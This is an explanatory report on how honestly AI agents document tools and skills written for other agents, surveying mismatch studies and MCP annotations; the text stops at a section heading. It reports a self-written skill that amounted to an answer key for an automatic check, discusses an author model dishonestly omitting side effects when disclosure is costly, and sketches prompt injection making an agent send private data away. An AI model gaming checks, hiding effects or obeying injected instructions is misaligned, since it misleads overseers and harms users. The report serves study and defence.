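# How Honestly AI Agents Document the Tools They Write for Other Agents

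## How AI agents came to write tools for other agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use software to take actions such as opening a file, querying a database, sending an email or moving money. It does each of these with a tool, a piece of code it can call to read data, compute something or change something outside itself. Every tool comes with a short description of what it does and what inputs it needs. In early 2025, people still wrote most of these tools and descriptions, but AI agents now write a large share of both for other agents to use.

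An agent that uses a tool normally sees its documentation but not its code. If the documentation leaves out that the tool uploads a file, or describes a safety check that the code lacks, the agent bases its decisions on false information. Many published descriptions contain such errors. In this report, the author model is the AI model that wrote the tool's code, its documentation or both, and the calling agent is the agent that reads the documentation and uses the tool. The same model can be both in separate sessions, but it normally starts the later session with no memory of having written the code.

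### Tools, servers, skills and registries

Tools differ in how much damage a mistaken call can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. A ticket search is a perception tool, and a tool that sends cryptocurrency is an action tool. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads count installations rather than calls, so they measure use only roughly, but the shift toward action tools is clear enough.

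Agents get many of their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The AI company Anthropic introduced this open standard in late 2024. A server usually bundles the tools for one environment, such as a calendar, a code host or a digital wallet. Stein's collection holds 19,388 public servers with 177,436 tools, about nine per server.

An agent skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The file opens with a name and a description, followed by the instructions. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. By July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) had collected 3,797,117 such files from 282,200 public code repositories. The description in one of them, Anthropic's own "web-artifacts-builder", recommends the skill for complex web pages with several components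 and advises against it for simple single-file ones. The instructions direct the agent to run two scripts from the same folder.

A registry is a public catalogue where authors publish tools or skills for others to find. Smithery is one for MCP servers, and skills.sh is one for skills. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) studies skills.sh because it lists only skills that someone has added with a specific command, whereas some other catalogues periodically scrape public code. Much reuse bypasses registries because developers copy folders from one project to another. Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of the files they collected are byte-for-byte copies of another file in the set, and Gao and colleagues found that 53% of reused skills never change after adoption. An error in a popular skill therefore spreads to many projects.

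### What the calling agent sees

Take a calendar tool named schedule_event, an example from Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide for developers. A call to it over MCP runs like this:

1. The agent's harness, which is the program that connects the model to files and other software, asks the MCP server what it offers. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input format.
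2. The harness puts this list into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds.
3. A user asks for a meeting with Jane next week. The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks schedule_event.
4. The model writes out a call: the name of the tool and a value for each input, such as the attendee and the length of the meeting.
5. The harness passes the call to the server. The server runs the code and returns a result, perhaps a date and an event number, and the model carries on from there.

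The tool's code never enters the model's context, so the calling agent learns of a side effect only if the tool's description or returned result mentions it. A side effect is anything a tool changes, sends or consumes beyond returning its result. For example, the schedule_event tool might also email everyone on the guest list or copy the calendar to an outside log.

An agent chooses a skill by its description alone, just as it chooses an MCP tool, but it can then read the skill's scripts before running them. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills load in stages. At startup, the agent receives only the name and description of each skill, roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a task seems to match, the agent loads the instructions, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens scripts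 and reference files only when it needs them.

Gao and colleagues point out that a person who reads an outdated instruction page may notice the problem and work around it, whereas an agent tends to act on what it has loaded. Destefanis and colleagues note that no compiler or type checker is involved when the model selects a skill.

### From a tool maker in 2023 to self-written skills

The practice of having one model write tools for another to call goes back at least to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. To cut costs, they had GPT-4 write a Python function once for each type of task and let GPT-3.5, which was weaker but cheaper, use it on every later instance.

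GPT-4 made each tool in three steps. First, it received three solved examples of a task and proposed a general function. If the function crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Second, it wrote tests from three further examples and ran them. If a test failed, GPT-4 corrected the way the test called the function but left the function itself unchanged, and repeated failure ended the attempt. Third, the system packaged the function with worked examples of how to turn a question into a call. For logic puzzles about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a search through all possible orders. For scheduling a meeting, it wrote code that intersects time intervals. On six kinds of task, the pair performed about as well as GPT-4 in both roles, at a much lower cost.

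Cai and colleagues also proposed a third model, a dispatcher, which keeps a store of finished tools. It looks for a tool that fits each new request and sets unfamiliar requests aside until there are enough to make a new tool. This design already included the idea of one agent leaving tools for others. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that built a library of its own skills, dates from the same period. *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several early systems that turned past work into reusable tools.

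Honest documentation mattered little in this setting. GPT-3.5 received the function's code along with the examples, so it did not depend on a separate description. The functions also did little except compute answers to puzzles, so there were few side effects to hide.

MCP and SKILL.md gave tools a common format, so an agent could use a stranger's tool without knowing where it came from. Support was widespread by July 2026. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine supported skills and eight supported MCP. It also reports the first agent-authored skills in its collection. One of the eleven agents, Hermes from Nous Research, has a built-in loop for improving its own skills.

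### How many tools AI agents write

Stein's study, from the UK AI Security Institute, has the best figures for MCP. It covers servers from GitHub and Smithery between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein looked for traces of AI coding agents in each project's public history and accepted any one of four:

- a "Co-Authored-By" line naming an AI agent in a commit (a saved change to the code) or a pull request (a proposed change), which coding agents add automatically;
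- a configuration file for an AI coding tool, such as CLAUDE.md;
- a commit or pull request from the account of a known AI bot;
- the name of an AI tool in a commit message or pull request.

To calculate the headline shares, Stein counted only traces of AI help from a project's first 30 days, so that a server would not count as AI-assisted just because its owner adopted a coding agent a year later. By this measure, 5,494 servers (28.3%) and 64,489 tools (36.3%) had AI help. The share of tools is higher because AI-assisted servers average about twelve tools each, compared with eight for the rest. The AI-assisted share of newly created servers rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the main AI assistant used on 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

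"AI help" here covers both a server that an agent wrote entirely and one whose owner only had a configuration file in the folder. The last of the four traces also produces false positives, because some AI tools have ordinary words as names.

The search for traces probably misses more AI involvement than it wrongly reports. A developer who copies code out of a chat window leaves no trace, and merging several commits into one can erase the co-author lines. Stein checked the method against Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, using the README files (the front-page documentation) of 197 projects. Pangram flagged 85 of them as AI-written. The search for traces flagged 55 projects, but only 24 of these were among Pangram's 85, a recall of 28.2%. This is not a plain error rate, because the search examines code history while Pangram examines prose. The prose is more relevant to the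 honesty of documentation, though, and in 61 of the 197 projects the README looked AI-written although the history showed no coding agent. In total, 116 of the 197 projects (59%) had a sign of AI involvement by at least one method.

The undercount also makes the steep rise harder to interpret. Some of the rise may come from better labelling, as people moved from chat windows, which leave no record of AI use, to coding agents that sign their commits. But a jump from 6% to 62% seems too large for labelling alone to explain.

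Better detection is unlikely to settle the matter. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the signatures from 7.8 million commits in 1,226 established projects and tested how well detectors could still find the agents' work. With agent commits at their actual share of 5.9%, the best detector on the full test set reached a precision of 0.332, so about two of every three commits it flagged were labelled human. The detectors relied mostly on long commit messages and large changes, not on the code. Signatures are also optional. Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor, another coding tool, lets them switch its signature off. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that counts based on signatures are a lower bound on the number of agent commits.

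An August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues examined 138,133 public skills and found explicit markers of AI generation on at least 14.4%, again a lower bound because many generated files carry no marker. This does not show that agents write fewer skills than servers, because Stein could search a project's whole early history, while a single skill file contains much less evidence. The marked skills had more safety and portability problems than the unmarked ones, but this correlation may exist only because careless authors are more likely to leave the marker in.

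### Who decides to publish

These figures all combine three situations with different implications for trust: a person publishes what an agent wrote, an agent stores a tool for later agents, or an agent publishes a tool without human involvement.

Most of what Stein measured was probably agents' work that people published. Stein describes today's AI-assisted tools as ones that people conceive and coding agents help build. In principle, someone has had the chance to compare each description with the code. The data don't show how often anyone does so, and a developer who let an agent write twelve tools in an afternoon may not have read all the descriptions.

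Some working systems have agents store tools for later agents, including the dispatcher of 2023, an early design, and Hermes, a current product, but there is no count of how common such systems are. The tools often stay on one user's machine or inside one company, where public surveys cannot find them. Stein expects that agents able to build reliable tools on the spot might even reduce the number of public tools, and concedes that monitoring public repositories would then stop being useful. It is also unclear how useful such tools are to agents other than the ones that wrote them. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) start from a plan for a shared library that agents would fill with skills drawn from one another's work, but leave open whether skills from other agents are better than the ones an agent writes for itself.

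Publication without any person is the least documented of the three. Stein mentions tools that AI both conceives and creates, but only as a future possibility. Destefanis and colleagues leave open how many skills agents create or maintain, although some of these skills could be counted because their dataset keeps bot accounts and the names of AI assistants in co-author lines. A commit from a bot account doesn't prove that no person was involved, since someone may have requested or approved the change. Publishing without a person is technically easy, because an agent with command-line access could run the command that adds a skill to skills.sh, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

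### What Anthropic optimised its tool descriptions for

Agents also rewrite existing descriptions, a practice Anthropic recommends in its guide. The developer first builds a prototype and has Claude Code generate dozens of realistic tasks with checkable answers. An agent works through the tasks with the tools. The developer then pastes the transcripts into Claude Code, which looks for where the agent got stuck and revises the code and descriptions together. Anthropic says most of the guide's advice came from repeating this process with its internal tools.

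The goal was to improve accuracy on held-out tasks, which were not used to make the revisions. For tools that connect to the workplace services Slack and Asana, Anthropic improved accuracy on these tasks beyond what its researchers had achieved by hand. It also recommends tracking running time, the number of calls, token use and tool errors. A tool's description can greatly affect these scores. For example, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, and a better description of the search tool stopped this.

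Accuracy of this sort is a reasonable goal, but it rewards honesty only in part. If a description includes a feature the code lacks, calls will fail when a task needs that feature, and the next revision may well remove the claim. But if the test for schedule_event checks only that the meeting is in the calendar, a description that omits the emails to guests scores as well as one that mentions them, and it is a few tokens shorter. Optimising for task success should therefore correct false claims more reliably than omissions, though this is an inference from the scoring, since Anthropic reports no measure of how complete the optimised descriptions were.

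The guide touches on disclosure when it notes that MCP has annotations, short labels that can indicate that a tool makes destructive changes or needs access to the open world. It also advises developers that what agents omit from their feedback can matter more than what they include.

### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from writing their own instructions from scratch. It used 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering, each with an automatic pass-or-fail check. In one session, an agent received a task and Anthropic's skill for creating skills, and was told to write a reusable skill but not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only that skill. Li and colleagues compared the results with those of the same agent using no skill and using skills curated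 by human experts. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, while curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. A few runs with self-written skills are missing, but too few to close the gap even if all of them had passed.

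*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a milder result from an earlier, 86-task edition of the benchmark, in which agents with self-written skills scored only 1.3 points lower than agents with no skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) lists tasks that have since been removed, added or given new instructions or environments, so the scores are not directly comparable. All the scores also come from particular models, and newer models may write better skills.

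Li and colleagues read a few runs, chosen for their extreme results, to find out why the self-written skills did so badly. Much of the loss was unrelated to the skills' content. In ten of twelve audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skill or mentioned it. In the Claude Code runs, both sessions shared one environment, and writing the skill could interfere with the task. One agent produced the correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before it wrote the skill. The clearest success was also suspect, because its skill was effectively an answer key, listing every element the automatic check would inspect.

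One failure, in a task to compute an object's mass from a 3D scan, did come from the documentation itself. The self-written SKILL.md listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and the accompanying script converted the units accordingly. In both runs the second agent ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand, with every other step correct. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. Ten days later the benchmark's maintainers changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, so the unit was evidently open to interpretation. The author model had stated a guess as fact, and the second agent accepted it, though it could have opened the script and looked at the data.

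## What an accurate tool description has to say

A tool description is accurate if an agent relying on it would correctly predict what happens when it calls the tool. To apply this definition to thousands of tools, researchers have to decide what counts as the description, which behaviour to compare it with, and how much a writer may leave out. Their answers differ, so the same tool can pass one standard and fail another.

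### A formal definition

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is everything the calling agent can see: the name, the input format and the plain-language text. C is the code. They compare the two on functions, written Φ (phi), and on effects on the environment, written Ψ (psi). Φ_claim is the functionality that the description states or implies, and Φ_act is what the code implements. Ψ_claim is the set of effects that the description discloses, and Ψ_act is the set that the code produces when it runs. A description–code mismatch exists when

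(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

where ⊈ means "is not a subset of". In words, there is a mismatch if the claimed and actual functions differ, or if at least one actual effect lies outside the claimed effects.

Under the definition, a description must match the tool's functions exactly, but it may list side effects that the code doesn't have. A writer could therefore satisfy the second condition by warning of every conceivable effect in every description, and the calling agent would learn nothing about which effects a tool actually has. Disclosure coverage is the share of a tool's actual side effects that its description mentions, and disclosure precision is the share of the mentioned side effects that the code actually has. If a tool writes a file and uploads it, but its description mentions the file and an email that the code never sends, coverage and precision are both one half.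 A catch-all warning would have full coverage but very low precision. The definition allows this because it requires full coverage but sets no minimum for precision.

The choice of D matters too. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, compare the code with a project's README and similar files instead of with each tool's own description. They report that the documentation of longport-mcp, a server for the trading service Longport, omits functions that submit and cancel orders. This omission would mislead someone deciding whether to install the server. But a calling agent might still see a tool named submit_order in the server's list, and Shi and colleagues count the name as part of the description.

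The words "or implies" leave room for disagreement. One real description in Shi and colleagues' collection reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (software that recognises text in images), but the code uploads the PDF to an outside service. "Local" could refer to the file or to the conversion. Shi and colleagues took it to mean the conversion, so they recorded a false claim as well as an undisclosed upload. A reader who took it to mean the file would record only the undisclosed upload.

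### Seven subtypes of mismatch

Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven subtypes and illustrate them all with a tool that searches for files.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches local files and cloud storage and merges the results |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
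| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the local file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Builds an index of the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Gives every user of the computer full access to the search folder, then searches |
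| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

The last three subtypes are undeclared side effects. In these examples the search returns the right files, so a calling agent that checks only the result has no reason to suspect anything.

The subtypes can overlap. For instance, a cloud search normally sends the file name to the cloud provider, so the undeclared function is also an undeclared flow of data. Shi and colleagues note that problems with functions and effects can occur together, but they count each case under one primary subtype.

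The formal definitions also do not cover every mismatch. In undeclared functionality, the claimed functions are a proper subset of the actual ones. In overclaimed functionality, the actual functions are a proper subset of the claimed ones, and in misclaimed functionality the two sets have nothing in common. If a description covers local and cloud files but the code searches local files and email, the sets overlap and neither contains the other, so the mismatch fits none of the three categories. It is best recorded as both an overclaim and an omission.

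### Soundness and completeness

"Process local files" is an odd entry in the table because it is incomplete rather than false. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) calls documentation sound if it doesn't contradict the code and complete if it fully describes the code.

One example is soft_br, a four-line function in html2text, an open-source program that converts web pages to text. Its entire documentation is "Soft breaks." That description is accurate, but the function also changes stored values that other functions use later, including one that determines how they format line breaks. To learn what those changes do, a developer or a model would have to search a file of more than 1,000 lines.

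A vague description easily passes the test of soundness because it rules out so little. "Process local files" is true of any tool that searches, compresses or deletes local files. It fails the test of completeness because the calling agent can't tell which of these the tool will do. If a reviewer penalises only false statements, a vague description is therefore the safest to write. Shi and colleagues found a published tool described as "Process some data", whose code only inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence. An agent could pick this tool for almost any task involving data.

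In these terms, an overclaimed function makes a description unsound, an undeclared function or side effect makes it incomplete, and a misclaimed function makes it both.

Full completeness is a demanding goal. Eghbali and colleagues define it as "documentation-to-code equivalence", which means that a given language model can generate the code from the documentation and the surrounding context. In practice, the generated code may look different as long as it behaves the same way. With such documentation, a model predicted the outputs of functions 12.8–24.5% more accurately than with documentation written by people or produced by a simpler automatic method.

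A tool description that passes the test of equivalence contains more than a calling agent needs. The agent has to know which folders a search covers, but not the algorithm, and every extra sentence takes up space in its context even if it never uses the tool. The test also gives the model the rest of the source file, which a calling agent normally doesn't have. A more suitable standard for tools is that everything in the description should be true and that it should include whatever could change the caller's decision.

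### Undeclared capabilities and unused declarations

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compare what a skill declares with what it does by using a fixed vocabulary. They list 29 capabilities in seven categories: network, filesystem, process execution, environment (settings that a program reads from the system it runs on), encoding, credentials and instruction-level threats. Here D is the set of capabilities that the skill's metadata declares, and A is the set that its code and instructions actually contain. Two subtractions give the errors:

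- A minus D is the set of undeclared capabilities. If a file-search skill declares only file reading but also uploads the query, this set contains network access.
- D minus A is the set of unused declarations. If the skill declares network access but only searches the local disk, network access falls into this set instead.

The instructions in SKILL.md count towards A because an agent acts on them. Wu and colleagues apply this rule even to commands in the metadata, treating them as part of what the skill does. One real skill was described as a messaging integration, but its metadata also contained an instruction to use it for all user questions.

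An undeclared capability is usually more dangerous than a missing feature because neither the user nor the agent has agreed to it. Wu and colleagues point out that a skill that silently reads credentials is worse than one that lacks an advertised feature. An agent can often detect a missing feature when a call fails or returns too little, and then try something else. But users may never learn that a skill has stolen a password, and they can't undo an upload.

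A skill that declares network access it doesn't need may receive a permission it shouldn't have, which violates the security principle of least privilege. If someone later adds an upload to the code, the permission is already in place. Overclaimed functions also mislead agents choosing between tools. An agent looking for a cloud search would prefer a tool that falsely advertises one over a tool accurately described as searching locally.

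Li and colleagues' risk measure excludes features that a description claims but the code lacks, because they consider these no threat. That is reasonable for ordinary features but not for safeguards. Shi and colleagues found a tool for submitting orders to a financial exchange whose description included a confirmation prompt requiring the user's explicit approval, but whose code submitted the order directly. An agent might call this tool without asking the user first because it expects the tool to request approval. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely", but its code ran any command it received and saved the changes. Both overclaims could do more harm than many omissions.

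A fixed vocabulary makes the comparison more consistent, but it also hides some errors. One tool in Shi and colleagues' collection has a description about weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates. Both tasks need a network request, so the two sets could be identical even though the description is wrong. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't record where data goes, so a call to the skill's own service looks the same as a call to any other address.

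### A profile lookup that also writes

A small example from Li and colleagues' paper makes these standards easy to compare. A tool named query_user_profile has the description "Query a user's profile information from the database by user ID." Its only input is the ID. The code reads the user's name and email address from the database, sets the user's last_access field to the current time, and returns the name and address.

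The claimed and actual functions agree. However, the description claims no effects, while the tool makes one write to the database, so this is a state-mutation mismatch under Shi and colleagues' definition. Disclosure coverage is zero out of one, and disclosure precision is undefined because the description mentions no effects. The description is sound, since the tool does query the profile, but it is incomplete.

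In practice, however, DCIChecker, the program that Shi and colleagues built to find mismatches, could judge a timestamp either way. It has a language model compare descriptions with code. Its prompts treat a lasting write as a mismatch when the description implies that the tool only reads, as "query" does here. But when two of its prompts lead to different answers, a third has the model consider whether the alleged problem is a significant violation or a "trivial nitpick".

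Whether a side effect is trivial depends on the task. Suppose a company wants to close dormant accounts, and an agent uses this tool to look up the name and address of every user. Each lookup marks the user as active by updating last_access. The returned data doesn't include that field, so the agent can't see the change, and by the end every user appears to have logged in that day. The tool's author could hardly have foreseen this use, but could have added "Also sets the user's last_access time to now" to the description. The agent could then have looked for another way to get the addresses.

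Li and colleagues also show the same description attached to code that deletes the user's record and returns "ok". This is misclaimed functionality, which no exemption for small effects would cover. The calling agent may notice that it received no profile, but only after the record has been deleted.

### Which effects are worth disclosing

Almost every program has some side effects, and a description that listed every temporary file and log entry would make the important ones hard to find. Writers therefore need a threshold for which effects to mention. Logging, caching and cost are hard to judge.

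Whether a description should mention logging depends largely on what the tool records and who can read it. DCIChecker skips Python's standard logging functions, so an ordinary diagnostic message doesn't count as a mismatch. But Shi and colleagues' paper opens with a weather tool that saves each requested city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends a report to an analytics service. They count this as a mismatch even though the developer may have had harmless reasons, such as personalised recommendations. A description can usually leave out error messages kept on the server's own machine, but it should mention a lasting record of what a user asked for, especially if that record goes to another company.

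Similarly, a result cached in memory for a minute rarely matters to anyone, but files left on disk can. Shi and colleagues also found a tool described as sending a document to a processing service and returning its text. Its code also leaves intermediate files on the disk, which can pile up over repeated calls and may contain the user's documents. *Tools* (2026), a page in the current Model Context Protocol specification, advises that if a tool creates something on a server, such as a shopping basket, its description should include how long the server keeps it. For example, it could state that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity, so that the model has this information before it creates one.

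The sources disagree about resource use. Shi and colleagues count undisclosed resource use as a mismatch if it exceeds a threshold, but their definition doesn't give the threshold a value, and the prompts in DCIChecker refer only to "excessive" consumption. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the protocol's C# library, doesn't count the use of computing resources as a side effect that would stop a tool from being read-only. No fixed number of seconds or megabytes would suit every tool, so a better threshold is the resource use a caller would expect from the description. For example, someone who asks for a search by file name expects the computer to read through some folders, not to index the whole disk. Fees are simpler, because a caller who is spending someone else's money needs to know the price.

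To decide whether a description should mention an effect, a writer can ask whether a caller who knew about it might skip the call, make it less often, choose another tool or check with the user first. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) apply much the same test to proposed tool labels. They say a label probably doesn't belong in the protocol if no client would behave differently because of it.

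This test relies on foresight, which can easily fail, as the last_access example shows. A safer rule is to disclose every lasting change to data and every transfer of data to another party, however minor it seems, and to use judgement only for diagnostics, temporary storage and use of computing resources. A reviewer can check whether a description follows this rule by reading the code, without guessing what future callers will care about. The rule also comes close to Shi and colleagues' advice that developers disclose additional functions, external data flows, changes to data and unusually high costs. For most tools, these disclosures should take no more than a sentence or two.

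### The MCP annotation fields

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets authors label a tool's behaviour with four true-or-false fields. These are mainly for the client, the part of the harness that communicates with the server, which can use them to decide whether to ask the user before a call. The table follows the wording in MCP's official Python library for the 28 July 2026 specification, and the last column gives the maintainers' examples of how a client might respond.

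| Field | Meaning if true | Default | Possible response if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | true | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open range of outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

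The fields destructiveHint and idempotentHint matter only if readOnlyHint is false. Each field defaults to the worst case, so if an author sets none of them, a client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its own system. Forgetting the annotations therefore causes unnecessary confirmations rather than hidden risks, at least with clients that respect the defaults. The maintainers concede that clients vary in whether they do.

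A wrong annotation is more dangerous than a missing one. A malicious server can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files, and the protocol cannot prevent this. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first discussed the fields, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should simply ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every field a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. For anyone who needs a guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code).

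Even honest annotations are too coarse to replace a written description. query_user_profile updates a timestamp, so its readOnlyHint has to be false, because the C# reference page says a read-only tool can't create, update or delete data. Its destructiveHint should arguably be true, because the update overwrites the previous date, and its idempotentHint is false because a second call changes the date again. The version that deletes the user's record has the same readOnlyHint and destructiveHint, but its idempotentHint is true because deleting a record twice has no additional effect. The annotations therefore make the version that deletes the record look slightly safer than the one that updates a timestamp.

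The fields also omit some of the effects discussed above, including cost, and openWorldHint doesn't distinguish a tool that fetches a public web page from one that uploads a private file. In March 2026 the maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including labels for secrets and unsafe output, but the July specification still has the same four fields and an optional display title.

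These details matter because tools can be dangerous in combination. If an agent can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can send messages out, an attacker can hide instructions in the text to make the agent send the data away. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches emails, whose risk depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. A tool's author cannot know which other tools will be present, but can state in the description whether the tool reads private data, returns text from outside or sends anything out.

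### Inaccuracy and dishonesty

All of these standards compare a description with code, and none depends on why the two differ. Shi and colleagues count a mismatch whatever the author intended, and the causes they list include both deliberate deception and ordinary ones, such as code that changed while its description stayed the same. Wu and colleagues sort mismatches into oversight and hostile intent, but they stress that a label such as "documentation error" describes "the artifact, not a developer's state of mind". Their human reviewers checked whether the skills had the reported capabilities, but did not check the intent labels.

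A description is inaccurate if it doesn't match the code. An inaccurate description is dishonest only if the model that wrote it had the correct information at the time and left it out or contradicted it. Every summary omits details, and leaving out a diagnostic log that no caller would care about is not dishonest. An omission is dishonest only if the model had reason to think the reader needed the information, for example because its instructions asked for all side effects.

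Suppose an author model builds a tool with a library that sends usage statistics to the library's makers, and nothing the model has seen reveals this. If the model describes the tool as fully local, the description is inaccurate but honest. It is also inaccurate but honest if a developer adds an upload a month later and forgets to update the text. If the model wrote the upload itself and still described the tool as fully local, the description may be dishonest. The calling agent is equally misled in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better information and regular checks can correct ignorance and outdated text, but a model that already has the information needs a reason to disclose it.

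The text and the code alone can't show which of these happened. Even the fact that the model wrote the code in the same session is weak evidence, since a model can overlook the consequences of a line it has just written. Three kinds of observation would be more convincing:

- The model's notes or visible reasoning mention the upload before it writes a description that omits or denies it. This is the most direct evidence.
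- The same model, when it receives the same code and a neutral request to list everything the tool changes or sends, reliably names the upload, although its descriptions leave it out. The request has to be neutral because leading questions distort the answers. When Shi and colleagues told a model to look for mismatches, it found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms.
- The model discloses the upload less often when disclosure has a cost, for example when its instructions mention that a registry rejects tools that send data out. If it can still list the upload correctly when asked, inability doesn't explain the change.

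Evidence of the first kind is easiest to find in coding agents' reports of what they did on a task, because there is often a log of the agent's actions to check them against. Published tools rarely come with such a log. For example, the self-written skill that gave a scan's units as millimetres was dishonest only if the model that wrote it recognised that it was guessing, and there is no way to tell from the skill file alone.

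## How often published tool descriptions are wrong

Estimates of the share of published tools with inaccurate descriptions range from about 11% to 91%. Most of the evidence comes from three large 2026 studies that used automated detectors to compare descriptions with code. Li and colleagues examined 10,240 MCP servers and found substantial mismatches in 13.6%. Shi and colleagues found mismatches in 1,907 of 17,030 tools (11.2%), and 35.0% of their 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. Wu and colleagues examined 49,943 skills from the registry of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found at least one deviation in 80.0% of them, or 91.0% by a different count.

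| Study | What it counted | Text it checked | Do false claims count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Servers whose documentation covers less than 80% of the code's features | README and similar files | No | 13.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Tools with a mismatch | Each tool's name, input format and description | Yes | 11.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | Servers with at least one mismatched tool | The same | Yes | 35.0% |
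| Wu and colleagues | Skills with at least one deviation | The skill's metadata | Yes | 80.0% or 91.0% |

### Why the figures differ

Shi and colleagues' two percentages describe the same 1,907 tools. The servers average about nine tools each, and a server counts toward the 35.0% if even one of its tools is mismatched.

Li and colleagues instead scored each server by how much of its code the documentation covers. They found a full match in 5,303 servers, a score between 80% and 100% in 3,544, between 40% and 80% in 1,079, and below 40% in 314. The 13.6% figure covers the servers that scored below 80%. Counting every server short of a full match would raise it to 48.2%, and counting only those below 40% would lower it to 3.1%.

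Suppose a server has ten tools, and one of them makes an undocumented file upload. Li and colleagues would probably score the server at around 90% and leave it out of their 13.6%. Shi and colleagues would record one mismatched tool out of ten and one mismatched server.

The two studies also cover different texts. If a README mentions an upload but the tool's own description doesn't, the server can pass Li and colleagues' check even though the calling agent isn't told about the upload. A server can also fail the check when its tool descriptions are accurate, because Li and colleagues look at functions throughout the code, including some that may not be tools. One of their examples, a framework for building MCP software called mcpx-py, contains an undocumented function, killtree, that can stop any process on the computer along with every process it started. Someone installing the framework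 would want to know this, but a calling agent could use killtree only if a server offered it as a tool.

If Shi and colleagues had left out overclaims, as Li and colleagues did, their share of mismatched tools would have fallen from 11.2% to about 7.2%. But they also excluded 2,170 tools that had no description. If these were counted as failures, 21.2% of the 19,200 tools they extracted would lack an accurate description. Many of these descriptions may be missing by accident. MCP's Python library can take a tool's description from the docstring, a comment at the top of the function, so a developer who doesn't write a docstring can publish a tool with no description.

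Wu and colleagues' figures are much higher mainly because a skill can fail their test in so many ways. A skill fails if it uses even one of their 29 capabilities without declaring it, or declares one without using it. Only the metadata counts as a declaration, and it is usually short, so a skill whose instructions openly tell the agent to run a command has an undeclared capability if its metadata doesn't mention running commands. The detector found an average of five deviations per skill. About 46% of the deviations were unused declarations, and more than half of those came from skills with no code, where the detector could only compare one piece of prose with another.

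The 80.0% and 91.0% figures differ because of how Wu and colleagues grouped similar deviations. The lower figure counts skills by name and includes only those with a deviation that fit one of 137 groups. The higher figure counts every skill separately and also includes those whose deviations fit none of the groups.

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of the same registry, ClawHub, found a lower rate. Two human reviewers independently labelled the 500 most-downloaded skills, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one inconsistency in 259 skills (51.8%). Their definition was narrower than the one Wu and colleagues used. They counted behaviour only if using the skill could trigger it and its effect was visible outside the skill's own files, and they considered claims anywhere in the skill, not only in the metadata. The most-downloaded skills may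 not be typical, but for a user choosing among popular skills, about half is a more useful estimate than 80% or 91%.

### Undeclared side effects

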